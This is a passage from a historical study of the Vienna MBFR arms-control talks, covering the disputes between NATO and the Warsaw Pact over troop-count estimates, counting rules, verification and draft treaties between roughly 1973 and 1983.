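The opposite fault, refusing to adjust an estimate, could be just as damaging, as it was in the 1950s. Between 1954 and 1959 the Soviet government announced cuts of more than two million men. American military analysts had good evidence of considerable reductions but kept their estimate at 4.2 million, the same as in 1948. They had missed a Soviet build-up during the Korean War, so subtracting the announced cuts from their figure would have given a total that was obviously too low. By the mid-1960s most of them were ready to accept the figure of 3.6 million that the Soviet leader, Nikita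 Khrushchev, had given for January 1960. Even then, each American service insisted that the cuts had fallen on a Soviet service other than its own counterpart.

In that case an official Soviet figure had proved more accurate than the American estimate. This shows that American analysts could keep a wrong total for years despite good evidence against it, though one case does not prove that the Pact's later figures were honest.

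### Bargaining within NATO

The allies had to present one set of figures in Vienna, so the American estimate was only a starting point. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, a cover note to a set of background papers, refers to the "bureaucratic mechanism" for reaching NATO-agreed estimates. It also calls manpower the principal "currency" of the negotiations.

Before the talks began, members of NATO's data group disputed some of the figures in a first draft on Pact ground forces, according to a working paper of February 1973 (NATO, 1973). The group had started with the Pact because, in September 1972, it had the data it needed on all the Pact countries but not on all the NATO ones.

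The allies had long argued about Pact strength in another series of NATO documents, MC-161, which guided military planning. According to the 1974 essay, each member wanted the threat to itself to look as large as possible. In the 1950s and 1960s, European governments also used the Pact's apparent superiority to argue that building up conventional forces was hopeless. American officials, who wanted these governments to spend more on conventional forces, produced lower estimates of Pact strength, and some Europeans accused them of "cooking the books". The United States mostly did not contest the European version and used its own figures at home.

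The author thought the data for Vienna were better, since the allies debated them on their merits and mostly accepted the American numbers. Some differences remained. In December 1973 the American agencies raised their estimate of Pact air forces to 202,000; West Germany had recently disclosed an estimate of 180,000. CIA and DIA expected the large increase to be awkward to explain to the allies, but noted that the new figure was closer to the West German one than the old figure had been. They thought the extra 2,000 ground troops might not be worth mentioning. In January 1975 CIA director William Colby told President Ford of "minor disagreements" between the American and NATO figures, according to National Security Council minutes (1975).

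At some point the differences became more serious. A single page of instructions in CIA files directed American delegates to enter a formal reservation if a NATO data conference voted for totals "materially higher" than those agreed in June. They were to state that the majority's data were not the most accurate available, and then supply better figures. They could consult the British delegation beforehand and were to welcome its support. The page is undated and does not give a year for "June", but its mention of the allied group in Vienna suggests 1973 or later.

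The instructions give accuracy as the reason for the reservation. Washington may also have wanted a figure it could defend, since a higher total would have justified larger Pact cuts but would have been easier to dispute. Either way, a majority of allied delegates could adopt a number that the United States, which had the most intelligence on the Pact, considered too high.

The allies also had to judge the American figures without seeing much of the evidence. In December 1973 the two agencies prepared arguments to support their new estimates "without disclosure of sensitive information". The United States showed West Germany some of the material from its technical sources, and the 1974 essay predicted that the Germans would soon want more and the other Europeans would be jealous. Secrecy was strict even within the American government. Bird and Bird write that finished reports seldom identified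 the particular source behind a conclusion, and that the rules changed little until the 1980s.

When NATO compiled data on both alliances in October 1975, it classified the figures for its own ground forces more highly than those for the Pact and put them under a separate cover (NATO 1975).

### The estimate for January 1983

Ten years of work produced a much more detailed estimate. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) gives the following figures for 1 January 1983.

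| | Ground forces | Of these, in divisions | Air forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces | 487,500 | 280,500 | 58,500 |
| East Germany | 123,500 | 61,500 | 38,500 |
| Poland | 234,000 | 99,000 | 92,500 |
| Czechoslovakia | 147,000 | 66,000 | 57,000 |
| Total (rounded) | 992,000 | 506,500 | 246,000 |

The ground total was 65,000 higher than in December 1973, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The later estimate counted all East European national air defence troops as air personnel, whereas the earlier one had included about 42,000 of them in the ground forces. Correcting for this difference alone would make the increase larger. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from added troops rather than better intelligence about existing ones.

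Analysts had assumed that as Soviet divisions reorganized and added subunits, their manpower grew in proportion. Evidence that arrived after January 1982 showed that this was wrong for at least part of the expansion. Some units had added subunits without gaining men, and some had shrunk. The analysts now put motorized rifle divisions at 85 per cent of wartime strength and tank divisions at 90 per cent, and cut their estimate for Soviet divisions by 11,800 men from the previous year.

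Part of the cut reflected the actual conversion of a motorized rifle division into a smaller tank division, but much of the rest came from correcting an assumption. At these manning levels, each percentage point across the Soviet divisions represented a little over 3,000 men, so an error of five points would have changed the estimate by about 16,000.

Other revisions more than offset the reduction. The analysts added about 9,100 men by reassessing rear services and military commandants' offices, including soldiers who worked in shops, officers' clubs, sports organizations and bands. They added 2,500 for training areas and 1,000 for newly identified depots. They also added 3,000 for regional and district military staffs in East Germany. The estimate for all Pact ground forces rose by 11,000 in a year, even though the estimate for the best-understood Soviet units had fallen by slightly more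 than 11,000.

The analysts warned that, with these additions, they might be counting some men in training and rear service units twice, or including civilians. Either mistake would make the total too high, which is the error the Eastern governments said NATO had made. The analysts did not say in the warning how many men were involved, and other errors could have made the total too low. They concluded that they had become less certain about Soviet forces.

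The rounding rules called for printed figures below 50 men to be given to the nearest five. The 1974 essay had warned that pressure from the talks could push analysts into more detail than their evidence justified, and this rule looks like an example.

### Why soldiers were hard to observe

In August 1983 Charles Hill of the State Department sent the White House *MBFR Options*, an interagency paper on the American position in Vienna (Hill 1983). The paper states that intelligence had "no direct means of counting men". Analysts had to infer totals from the structure of units and from assumptions about Eastern manning practices, for which they had only fragmentary evidence.

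The paper rated manpower limits as much harder to verify than limits on strategic weapons, because satellites could photograph missile silos one by one. Tanks were harder to count than silos but were still large and distinctive, and CIA and DIA (1974) raised their tank estimate for the reduction area that May by only 3 per cent, from 15,500 to 16,000.

Soldiers could also join a unit without changing its appearance. According to Hill's paper, if the Soviet Union spread reinforcements among units already in the area, American intelligence would find them extremely difficult to detect unless the numbers were very large. Analysts might need months to demonstrate even a large increase. They would have low confidence in their figures for non-combat units even with inspectors on the ground. These units made up about a quarter of Pact ground forces, or nearly 250,000 men on the 1983 estimate.

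This uncertainty mattered less for NATO's defence than for its negotiators, who had to certify that the other side was at 700,000 men. The agencies expected to notice promptly if the Pact formed large new combat units or made other changes that threatened the alliance. But they might miss a violation of up to "several tens of thousands" of men if the structure of units did not change.

American intelligence officials had foreseen much of this. In 1970 and 1971 they repeatedly cautioned the White House staff, the Pentagon and the arms control agency against proposals to limit manpower without tying the men to particular units. Limits tied to units would have let analysts check whether a named division had left, which they could do well. NATO partly followed this advice when it asked for the withdrawal of a Soviet tank army, but the common ceiling still required a total for every soldier in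 the area, including cooks, clerks and bandsmen.

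## The Eastern figures and the argument over who counts as a soldier, 1976–1980

The Warsaw Pact states negotiated in Vienna for more than two years without giving any figures for their own troops, though they did not accept the ones NATO had presented in November 1973. On 10 June 1976 the Soviet representative gave the Eastern totals as 805,000 men in the ground forces and 182,300 in the air forces, or 987,300 altogether. NATO's estimate for the same forces was 174,700 higher.

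### Why the East gave figures

An Eastern proposal had made figures hard to avoid. In January 1976 Brezhnev proposed to Kissinger, now secretary of state, that the United States and the Soviet Union begin by withdrawing troops equal to 2 or 3 per cent of their alliances' total strength in the area. According to the transcripts in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, Kissinger asked the next morning for the total used to calculate the percentage. "We can't give a reply until we know what your number is," he told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Gromyko promised an answer soon.

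The dispute over nearly 175,000 men would have made little difference to this proposal, changing the Soviet withdrawal by only about 3,500 to 5,000. In February Brent Scowcroft, by then national security adviser, told President Ford that a 2 per cent cut would require the Soviet Union to withdraw about 23,000 men, and a 3 per cent cut about 35,000. With the total that the East gave in June, the same percentages would have meant withdrawing 19,700 or 29,600.

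Soviet negotiators had been pressing the West to agree on definitions. In December 1975 Oleg Khlestov, the chief Soviet delegate, complained that NATO still refused to assign similar kinds of forces to the same service. A National Security Council memorandum written for Kissinger in May 1976 described definitions as the main Soviet concern since the previous summer.

At first the two sides had seemed to agree to count all soldiers and airmen on active duty and leave out reservists, paramilitary forces, civilians and sailors. They disagreed mainly over the line between ground and air forces. But in the negotiating round before the memorandum, the Soviet side withdrew its draft definition and made several arguments for a smaller Eastern total. Its negotiators pointed out that Pact units were below full strength and proposed counting only combat and combat-related forces. They wanted to leave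 out soldiers who did jobs that civilians did in NATO, as well as soldiers in schools, clubs and institutes.

The memorandum concluded that the Soviets were "maneuvering to reduce or eliminate the disparity" between the two alliances. Its author had expected them to present figures at the end of the round. Instead, the Eastern negotiators seemed confused and uncertain, perhaps because their own governments had not yet settled the rules.

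The June figures fitted the American prediction well. By the State Department's later account, the Eastern total was only a few thousand above the total NATO had declared for itself. This suited the Eastern governments, which had always maintained that the two sides were equal, and the arguments for a smaller count had come just before the figures. But even an honest declaration requires first deciding whom to include, so the timing does not prove that anyone adjusted the figures to show equality.

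The West could not examine the Eastern rules right away. On 29 June Khlestov refused to answer questions about the figures until NATO presented comparable ones. When Kissinger met Gromyko in New York in September, he asked whether they could start discussing the basis of the Eastern numbers. Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Korniyenko, replied, "Not before your figures."

### NATO's answer and the French troops

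Kissinger explained that NATO was having trouble with its own total. France refused to let its allies include French troops in the figures. The Americans were looking for a number that excluded these troops but still let them assure the East that NATO could not use them to evade a ceiling.

On 15 December 1976 Stanley Resor, the American representative in Vienna, presented the Western data, which put NATO's direct participants at 731,000 men in ground forces and 190,000 in air forces. Resor said that more precise compilation had added about 14,000 men to NATO's ground total since the talks began, and that the estimate for Pact ground forces had risen by somewhat more. Bowman gives the revised Western estimate of Pact ground forces as 962,000, 37,000 above NATO's opening figure.

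The following table gives both sides' figures for 1 January 1976.

| | Pact forces, Eastern figures | Pact forces, Western estimate | Data discrepancy | NATO direct participants, Western figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | 962,000 | 157,000 | 731,000 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 | 190,000 |
| Total | 987,300 | 1,162,000 | 174,700 | 921,000 |

Khlestov immediately asked why the Western figures covered only direct participants, since NATO's earlier ground total had not been limited to them. The coverage had indeed changed since 1973, when NATO gave a total of 777,000. Subtracting Resor's 14,000 from the new figure of 731,000 leaves 717,000 for the direct participants, so the 1973 total must have included about 60,000 other men. These were almost certainly the French, whose ground forces the International Institute for Strategic Studies put at 58,000 in 1975.

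The Eastern claim of equality depended heavily on counting those 60,000 French troops. If each side's figures for its own forces were correct, the Pact had 74,000 more ground troops than NATO without the French, but only 14,000 more with them. Including the French reduces the difference in combined ground and air forces from 66,300 to 6,300. In his chapter on the Vienna talks in the study directed by Lellouche and Paolini, Walter Schütze puts the Pact's admitted lead at only about 15,000 ground troops, which makes sense only if French troops count on the Western side.

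Khlestov also told Resor that, at first sight, the Western data on NATO's forces did not match Eastern estimates. The later argument, however, was almost entirely about the figures the Pact had declared for its own forces.

In his statement, Resor also put the Pact's lead over NATO in ground troops at more than 150,000. This figure is easy to confuse with the data discrepancy of 157,000, which was the difference between the Western and Eastern counts of the Pact's troops. The two numbers were similar because the Eastern count put the Pact almost level with NATO. If NATO had accepted that count, it would have conceded that the imbalance it had come to Vienna to correct barely existed.

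Resor told the other delegations that there must be "some rational explanation", probably that the two sides had used different counting rules. He described the Western rule and asked for the Eastern one, but did not accuse the East of lying. This gave the Eastern governments a way to revise their figures without admitting to a false declaration.

### How the baseline set the size of the cut

Because the proposed ceiling was fixed, each additional soldier counted in the baseline added one to the required cut. Brady calls this the crux of the data issue and puts the Pact's resulting cut in ground forces at 105,000 on Eastern figures and more than 260,000 on Western figures, compared with 91,000 for NATO.

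| | Pact, Eastern figures | Pact, Western estimate | NATO, including French troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 805,000 | 962,000 | 791,000 |
| Ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Required cut | 105,000 | 262,000 | 91,000 |
| Cut as a share of the baseline | 13 per cent | 27 per cent | 12 per cent |

The NATO cut of 91,000 implies a baseline of 791,000, which is Resor's 731,000 plus the 60,000 French troops. *Soviet Conventional Forces and the Military Balance in Europe*, a CIA briefing from August 1976, likewise put NATO's ground forces in the area at 790,000. But no agreement in Vienna could reduce the French contingent, so the other allies would have had to make the whole cut themselves. If both the baseline and the ceiling had excluded the French, NATO would have needed to withdraw only 31,000 men.

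The disputed 157,000 men were 16 per cent of the Western estimate of Pact ground forces, an error that looked tolerable in an estimate of a whole army. But they were also 60 per cent of the cut that the West was asking for, and one and a half times the cut that the East would have made on its own figures.

The height of the ceiling affected how important the error was.

| Ceiling | Pact cut, Eastern figures | Pact cut, Western estimate | Disputed men as a share of the larger cut |
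|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 5,000 | 162,000 | 97 per cent |
| 700,000 | 105,000 | 262,000 | 60 per cent |
| 600,000 | 205,000 | 362,000 | 43 per cent |

The dispute over the data mattered most under a high ceiling, which would have required the smallest reductions. With a ceiling of 800,000, the East could have complied on its own figures by sending home 5,000 men, while NATO would have expected 162,000 to leave.

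Smaller revisions to Western estimates also changed the size of the cut NATO sought. The CIA briefing put Pact ground forces at 950,000, or 12,000 fewer than the Western estimate in Bowman's table. Under the higher figure, 12,000 more Eastern soldiers would have to leave. Between 1973 and 1976, revised Western estimates had raised the cut NATO wanted by 37,000. To the East, NATO's demand could seem to grow whenever Western analysts revised their estimates.

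According to Brady, the West wanted agreed data both to calculate the cuts and to monitor the limits afterwards. A ceiling does not strictly need an agreed baseline, since each alliance could promise to have no more than 700,000 men in the area by a certain date and work out for itself how many to withdraw. But NATO would then have had to check how many men remained, and its intelligence agencies could not count soldiers directly. They could much more easily watch a withdrawal of known size, especially if whole divisions left.

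If NATO had signed an agreement based on the Eastern figures and the Pact had then withdrawn exactly 105,000 men, Western analysts would still have estimated Pact forces at 857,000. Allied governments would have had to either accuse the Pact of exceeding the ceiling by 157,000 men or abandon their own estimate.

Eastern delegates replied that agreed data were unnecessary because the two sides were already equal and could both make their reductions from essentially the same level. They considered the discrepancy a false issue that the West was using to put off serious talks. But the claim of equality could not settle the dispute, because it assumed that the Eastern figures were right.

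### Counting by uniform and counting by function

Brady suggests that different counting rules may have caused the discrepancy. The West counted everyone in an army uniform as ground forces, while the East counted everyone who performed a function normally assigned to ground forces.

The uniform rule was easier to apply because an official with a personnel list could use it without judging what each soldier did. The functional rule came closer to measuring an army's ability to fight, but someone had to decide which functions were normal for ground forces. In December 1976 the East had still not explained how it made those decisions.

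American analysts had themselves considered sorting Pact troops by function. In a memorandum of December 1973, CIA and DIA explained that the West's division into ground and air forces fitted the Pact badly. Poland and Czechoslovakia had separate national air defence commands, and the analysts had to divide their men between ground and air. They called this division arbitrary and mostly unsupported by good intelligence.

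The memorandum therefore offered an alternative table with three categories.

| | Ground | National air defence | Air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By uniformed service | 927,000 | no separate category | 202,000 | 1,130,000 |
| By function | 886,000 | 93,000 | 150,000 | 1,130,000 |

The two schemes covered the same 1,130,000 men, apart from small rounding differences. The American version of functional counting moved men between categories, while the Eastern version could remove them from the total.

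The agencies expected the functional categories to be clearer to the East and easier for American intelligence to support. They also warned that the allies were not used to the categories and might resist them. No one had yet worked out how the change would affect the ratio between NATO and Pact forces.

The memorandum noted that Pact negotiators had not objected to the two-service division, and suggested that they might have realized that "the current categories tend to encourage undercounting Pact manpower". The agencies did not explain this remark, but they probably meant that men in a separate air defence command did not clearly belong to either service, so a count of two services could easily miss some of them. American officials knew before the dispute began that their own categories might produce totals that were too low.

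### Hard cases

The ground and air totals depended partly on how air defence troops were classified. The American agencies counted all 22,100 men in East Germany's combined air and air defence command as air personnel. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, they counted 29,300 air defence troops as air personnel and 41,600 as ground troops. A Polish missile crew might therefore appear in the ground total, while an East German crew with much the same job appeared in the air total.

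Khlestov's demand that similar forces be counted under the same service was reasonable in this case. If the West had moved the 41,600 men out of the ground count, the Pact's ground baseline and required cut would both have fallen by that number, and the discrepancy in ground forces would have shrunk by more than a quarter.

However, the men would then have appeared in the air total, where the Eastern figure was also lower than the Western one. Moving soldiers between services could not explain the gap of 174,700 men in the combined total. Either the East had left some men out of both categories, or the Western estimate included men who did not exist.

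Border guards were a harder case for the functional rule. CIA and DIA had left 120,000 to 175,000 border and internal security troops out of their estimate. Some of these troops served in units with tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and the agencies thought these units could fight almost as well as regular ground forces. At least some of them could count as soldiers by function, but the Western rule left them out because they belonged to other uniformed organizations.

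Both sides had accepted this exclusion before the dispute over totals began, and it favoured the East. The excluded forces were about as large as the data discrepancy. Leaving them out also allowed a government to get under a ceiling by transferring soldiers to its border force.

Construction troops could be even harder to classify. NATO's *Report by the Chairman of the Sub-Group on Data Support* (1977), a working paper on how the allies should compile their figures, placed construction engineers among the service support units and so counted them in the ground forces. A rule based on function might treat a conscript who repaired bridges for a tank division as a soldier and one who built blocks of flats as a civilian. But the same unit might build flats in peacetime and repair bridges in war.

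Military schools raised a similar problem. NATO's working paper counted soldiers who were on courses, in basic training, on leave or in hospital, as long as they remained on their unit's rolls. It also counted training units. The Soviet negotiators wanted to leave out men in schools, clubs and institutes, arguing that they were not combat forces. But instructors and cadets could join combat units in an emergency, and a limit that excluded them would give governments an incentive to enlarge their schools.

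The strongest Eastern argument concerned jobs that soldiers did in the Pact and civilians did in NATO. For example, an Eastern supply depot might employ 100 soldiers, while a Western depot doing the same work employed 30 soldiers and 70 civilians.

| Counting rule | Eastern depot | Western depot |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone in army uniform | 100 | 30 |
| Leave out soldiers in jobs that civilians do in NATO | 30 | 30 |
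| Count everyone who works there | 100 | 100 |

The uniform rule makes the Eastern army look 70 men stronger, although the depots provide the same support, so it is misleading as a comparison of fighting power. An agreement to limit soldiers still had good reason to include the 70 storemen, because the Eastern commander can order them to pick up rifles and his Western counterpart cannot order civilian employees to do so. Negotiators could have made the comparison fairer by adding NATO's civilians, but both sides had agreed to leave civilians out.

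The Soviet side also objected to the exclusion of West Germany's Standby Readiness Reserve, arguing that the reserve was really an active force and that NATO should either count it or let the Pact leave out a force of similar size. The CIA briefing gives some support to the worry behind this objection. It estimated that in the first three days of mobilization NATO would call up 600,000 reservists in the central region and the Pact 350,000, and reported that Soviet leaders were particularly concerned about West German mobilization.

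Excluding reservists therefore suited NATO, but the proposed compensation would have made the data problem worse. If the Pact left out active soldiers to balance West German reservists, its declared total would understate its active strength by a negotiated amount that observers could never check against units in the field.

The Soviets also argued that Pact units were below full strength, a point that did not depend on how soldiers were defined. American analysts agreed. According to the CIA briefing, no Pact division in Central Europe was at full wartime strength, and some East European divisions had only a core of permanent staff. The analysts already allowed for this in their estimates, but they might have underestimated the number of empty posts. Agreeing on whether to count cooks, cadets and border guards would not have revealed such an error.

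### The breakdown of March 1978

The delegations argued well into the summer of 1977 about how to organize the data. In March 1978 both sides presented more detailed figures. Brady reports that the discrepancy turned out to be greatest in the Soviet and Polish forces.

Bowman, citing a 1983 congressional report, attributes about 80,000 men of the gap to Polish troops whom the East did not regard as active combat forces, and about 50,000 to Soviet troops the East had not accounted for. That leaves about 45,000 of the combined discrepancy of 174,700. Bowman thought the smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops might come from definitions or from the normal uncertainty of Western estimates.

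A disagreement over definitions could plausibly explain much of the Polish gap. Poland was in the reduction area, so its total included a defence ministry, military schools, depots and other national institutions, as well as the men of its air defence command. A functional rule might exclude such posts. But 80,000 men were more than a third of the Polish ground force that CIA and DIA had estimated in 1973, so the East would have needed a very broad exclusion to remove that many.

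Definitions were a less convincing explanation for the Soviet gap. Most Soviet ministries and academies were in the Soviet Union, so excluding schools and administrative offices would have removed relatively few men from the count. Bowman points out that 50,000 men equaled more than four Soviet divisions.

Western analysts could have produced a gap this large by assuming too many men in each of several hundred units, even if they had identified every unit correctly, so it did not necessarily mean that the Soviet Union was hiding four divisions. The gap was only slightly larger than the 46,000-man error that American agencies had allowed for in their 1973 estimate of Soviet ground forces. The East might also have left out Soviet support troops or understated its figures.

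The breakdown showed that the gap was uneven, which weakened the hope that one difference in counting rules would explain all of it. Discussing definitions might resolve much of the disagreement about Poland but almost none of the disagreement about Soviet troops, the troops NATO cared about most.

### Equal ceilings on Eastern terms

On 8 June 1978 the Eastern states accepted the principle of equal ceilings, which they had resisted since 1973. Schütze describes their proposal as a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops on each side, with air forces frozen at 200,000. In a first stage, the Soviet Union would withdraw 30,000 men and the United States 14,000. The East still wanted reductions in nuclear warheads and the aircraft and missiles that carried them.

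After years of demanding equal percentage cuts, the East agreed that both alliances should end up with the same number of soldiers. This was a major concession in principle, but Brady notes that the offer depended on the West accepting the Eastern figures.

On those figures, the West's formula of equal ceilings would have required the Pact to cut its ground forces by 105,000 men, only 14,000 more than NATO. The East's own 1973 proposal, for cuts of about 17 per cent, would have required a larger Pact reduction of about 137,000 from the same baseline.

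The proposed limit of 200,000 air personnel would also have required little of the East. The East had declared 182,300, so it could have added 17,700. By the Western estimate, the Pact was already at the limit.

The Eastern offer may still have been sincere. If the Eastern figures were correct, the proposal was fair and would have left the two alliances equal, but if the Western figures were correct, NATO would have reduced its forces to 700,000 while the Pact kept 857,000.

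The apparent progress of June 1978 made the data more important. The two sides had previously disagreed about both the formula and the data. Now they agreed on a ceiling for ground troops, but their figures for how many men the Pact had to cut to reach it still differed by 157,000.

The East also continued to seek limits on individual armies. On 28 June 1979 it accepted collective reductions but wanted each direct participant to cut its forces in proportion to its share of its alliance's total. Each was to announce this commitment before signing a first agreement. By Brady's calculation, West Germany would have had to provide about 45,000 of NATO's 91,000-man reduction, and the United States about 23,000. The East also wanted national ceilings after the reductions.

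Proportional cuts would have made national data more important, because a low figure for one army would have reduced its share of the collective cut and increased its allies' shares. The delegations would have needed to agree on national figures as well as the two alliance totals.

### The request for divisional data

Western negotiators wanted to find the source of the gap by comparing smaller groups of troops, so they asked both sides to provide figures for individual divisions and to discuss their counting rules at length.

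| Unit | Western estimate | Eastern declaration | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank division | 9,500 | 9,500 | no difference |
| Rifle division | 12,000 | 10,500 | the West assumed too many men, or the East understated them |
| Construction brigade | 2,000 | not listed | the East does not count construction troops |
| Signal regiment | 1,000 | not listed | the regiment has left, or the East has omitted it |
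| Total | 24,500 | 20,000 | |

The totals alone would show the West only that 4,500 men were in dispute. With the list, its negotiators could ask about three particular units. They might settle the construction brigade's status by agreeing on a rule for whom to count. New photographs or intercepted signals might show whether the regiment was still in its barracks.

The rifle division's strength would be harder to verify. Both sides agree that the division exists, but photographs cannot show whether it has 10,500 or 12,000 men, so someone would have to inspect it or trust its records. If small differences across many units caused most of the Soviet gap, divisional figures would show where the differences were but not which side was right.

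According to Brady, Eastern delegates argued that the West could not guarantee that the next level of detail would resolve the discrepancy. They called the exercise useless and accused the West of using it to extract information about the structure of Pact forces.

The accusation had some basis. NATO's 1977 working paper included a standard form for recording major combat units, with entries for the town where each Pact unit was based, its estimated wartime and actual strength, and how many days it would need to be ready to move. NATO had to estimate the strengths. Eastern figures would have improved those estimates and helped Western planners judge which divisions depended most on reservists.

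NATO governments also knew that such details were sensitive, since they guarded the data on their own ground forces more closely than the data on the Pact's. They were in effect asking the East to open its records to test NATO's estimates of Pact units, but they could not fully justify those estimates without exposing their intelligence sources.

But the information was useful for arms control for the same reasons it was useful for intelligence. The West could not find the source of a discrepancy in a secretive army's figures without learning something about how that army was organized. It was also proposing that both sides provide more data. If the Eastern states would not disclose a division's strength even in a mutual exchange, NATO had little reason to expect that they would later let observers check whether the division's men had gone home.

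The refusal does not show why the figures differed. A government might withhold detailed figures to protect military secrets even if its total was accurate, or because it feared they would expose a false total.

### The update of 1980

In February 1980 the East argued that the figures for January 1976 were no longer a valid basis for negotiations, and proposed that each side provide new ones for its own forces as of 1 January 1980. The delegations exchanged the new figures in June. Brady reports that the discrepancy in Pact ground forces was still about 150,000 men.

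Forces had changed in the meantime. On 6 October 1979 Brezhnev had announced that up to 20,000 Soviet soldiers would leave East Germany within a year, and the new reference date fell during that period. However, if both sides had recorded the same withdrawal, it would have lowered both totals equally and left the gap unchanged.

Schütze considers the whole argument over data absurd, partly because the number of troops in the area was constantly changing. He cites the Soviet withdrawal and a later increase of more than 40,000 in US forces in West Germany. He is right that an agreed figure could soon have become outdated. But changes of this size do not explain a gap of 150,000 between two counts for the same day, especially when the gap had hardly changed in four years.

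Because the gap persisted, a clerical mistake in 1976 or a mismatch of dates is unlikely to explain it. The persistence suggests that at least one side kept repeating the same exclusion, assumption or false statement. New totals could not show which it was. Schütze also thought that the dispute served mainly to hide a deadlock, and the positions of 1980 lend this some support. The West would not agree to reductions until the data dispute was resolved, and the East maintained that the figures already presented were sufficient.

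## Attempts to get round the dispute, 1979–1986

Almost every proposal made in Vienna between December 1979 and February 1986 raised the question of whether the two alliances could agree on a manpower ceiling without first agreeing on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact already had.

NATO still held that it needed agreed totals, both to calculate the cuts and to judge compliance later. President Reagan repeated the argument about calculating cuts in a statement of 19 April 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984). Jonathan Dean, a former head of the American delegation, made the argument about compliance in *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* (The Christian Science Monitor, January 1986). The East replied that both alliances would finish at the same level, so a treaty only had to set that level.

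The East had the better argument on the size of the cuts. Each alliance could use its own records to work out how many troops it had to withdraw to reach an agreed ceiling, so the two sides did not first have to agree on current troop numbers.

The West was right, however, that NATO would still need a way to count the remaining Warsaw Pact troops after any reductions. Unless inspections or some other measure gave it a better view of those forces, the two sides would have disagreed about troop numbers again when judging compliance.

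How much this mattered depended on what the two sides promised each other.

| Promise | What the other side must be able to check |
|---|---|
| To withdraw a fixed number of men | whether those men have left |
| Not to increase forces (a freeze) | whether anyone has added men, whatever the starting total |
| To stay under a ceiling | the total itself |

Only a ceiling required NATO to know the troop total. NATO could check a withdrawal without an agreed baseline, provided that whole units left, and it could in principle check a freeze by looking for additions, even if its estimate of the starting total was wrong.

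### A smaller first phase, 1979–1980

On 20 December 1979 NATO proposed a first phase in which the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. According to Brady, the two sides would first have to agree only on the number of American and Soviet ground troops. They would leave weapons and the other armies to a second phase, but every direct participant would promise at the outset to join it and help resolve the rest of the data discrepancy.

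This set aside the figures for Poland, where the gap was widest, but not those for Soviet troops, where differences in definition explained the smallest share of the gap. Nauta (1988), in *Logistics Implications of Maneuver Warfare*, cites figures from Dean for forces in 1980.

| Pact forces, 1980 | Western estimate | Eastern figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ground troops | 475,000 | 423,000 | 52,000 |
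| All ground troops | 956,000 | 815,000 | 141,000 |
| Air forces | 224,000 | 182,000 | 42,000 |

The Western and Eastern counts of Soviet troops differed by 52,000, much more than the withdrawal NATO was asking for. The West could have observed three Soviet divisions leaving without resolving this difference, but it also wanted a limit on the Soviet troops who stayed. After a withdrawal of 30,000 men, that limit would have been 445,000 on the Western estimate and 393,000 on the Eastern figures.

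NATO's proposal also included seven associated measures. Each side would announce in advance when troops were leaving their garrisons for exercises or other activities, and invite observers. It would give notice of ground troops moving into the reduction area and send them through declared entry and exit points, where the other side could station observers. It would accept up to 18 inspections a year, exchange information about its forces, and not interfere with "national technical means", chiefly satellites.

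In 1973 the East had argued that satellites were enough for verification and that anything more was an excuse for spying. The West answered that satellites were of little use in bad weather. The new package gave the East a further grievance, because its rules on notice and observers for troops leaving their garrisons would also apply in the western Soviet Union, well outside the reduction area.

Eastern delegates at first called the plan a step backward because it offered a smaller American withdrawal than before and no cuts in weapons. On 10 July 1980 they proposed that 20,000 Soviet soldiers leave in return for 13,000 Americans. They presented this as an exchange of 40,000 for 13,000 by counting the 20,000 soldiers Brezhnev had already promised to withdraw from East Germany. They also accepted for the first time that "special procedures" might guarantee that withdrawn troops stayed away,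 but did not propose any.

On the same day the East moved closer to the West on national ceilings. It proposed that no country provide more than half of the 900,000 men allowed to its alliance. Helmut Schmidt, by then West German chancellor, had suggested a similar rule in March 1979 as a "personal idea". The rule would have limited the West German army without singling it out.

Under the Eastern proposal of 13 November 1980, each alliance would freeze its total forces for three years on the basis of the figures that the two sides had already presented, without first agreeing on the data. The Soviet ambassador called the collective freeze a concession because it would leave each alliance some "elbow room" to shift troops among its members. NATO had also wanted a collective freeze between the two phases, but only after the two sides had settled the data.

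The freeze was difficult because East and West had already presented different totals for the Pact. If the limit were the Eastern total of 815,000 ground troops, the Pact would have been 141,000 over it on the first day by the Western count. A limit at the Western total would have let the Pact add 141,000 men by its own count. The governments might instead have promised not to increase their existing forces, whatever their size. But NATO would then have had to detect increases, and American intelligence thought it could miss tens of thousands of men.

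### Two draft treaties, 1982–1983

In July 1982 NATO presented a complete draft treaty that left the most important numbers blank. Luns, NATO's secretary general, had circulated the text to the allies a month earlier in *MBFR* (1982). Under the draft, all direct participants would commit at the outset to the common collective ceilings and reach them in four stages over seven years.

The ceilings of "approximately 700,000" and "approximately 900,000" stood in square brackets. NATO's guidance allowed its negotiators to explain that the brackets did not mean a change of aim, and that precise figures would follow once the two sides had resolved the data question. An annex was to record how many men each side had at the time of signature, but it had dots in place of the numbers. The two sides could not sign the treaty until they agreed on those numbers.

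In the first stage the United States would again withdraw 13,000 men and the Soviet Union 30,000. Each alliance would then make the rest of its cuts in three equal parts.

| Stage | Timing after entry into force | Pact cut, Western estimate | Pact cut, Eastern figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | within one year | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Second | third year | 75,300 | 28,300 |
| Third | fifth year | 75,300 | 28,300 |
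| Fourth | seventh year | 75,300 | 28,300 |
| Total (rounded) | | 256,000 | 115,000 |

Only the first stage was the same on both sets of figures, because the draft set it as a fixed number of men. It could therefore have gone ahead without an agreed baseline, and most later attempts at compromise concentrated on it.

The draft also gave NATO some protection if the baseline proved wrong. Each new stage would begin only if the parties were satisfied with the previous one. A joint commission would look into complaints, and either side could suspend further cuts if the commission failed to settle a dispute quickly. NATO could therefore have stopped after the first stage if it doubted the numbers, but it still insisted on agreed data before signature.

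On 23 June 1983 the Pact presented its own draft. The United States and the Soviet Union would cut first as an example to the others, all forces would then freeze, and within three years each alliance would reduce to 700,000 ground and 200,000 air personnel. The draft required no agreement on starting figures.

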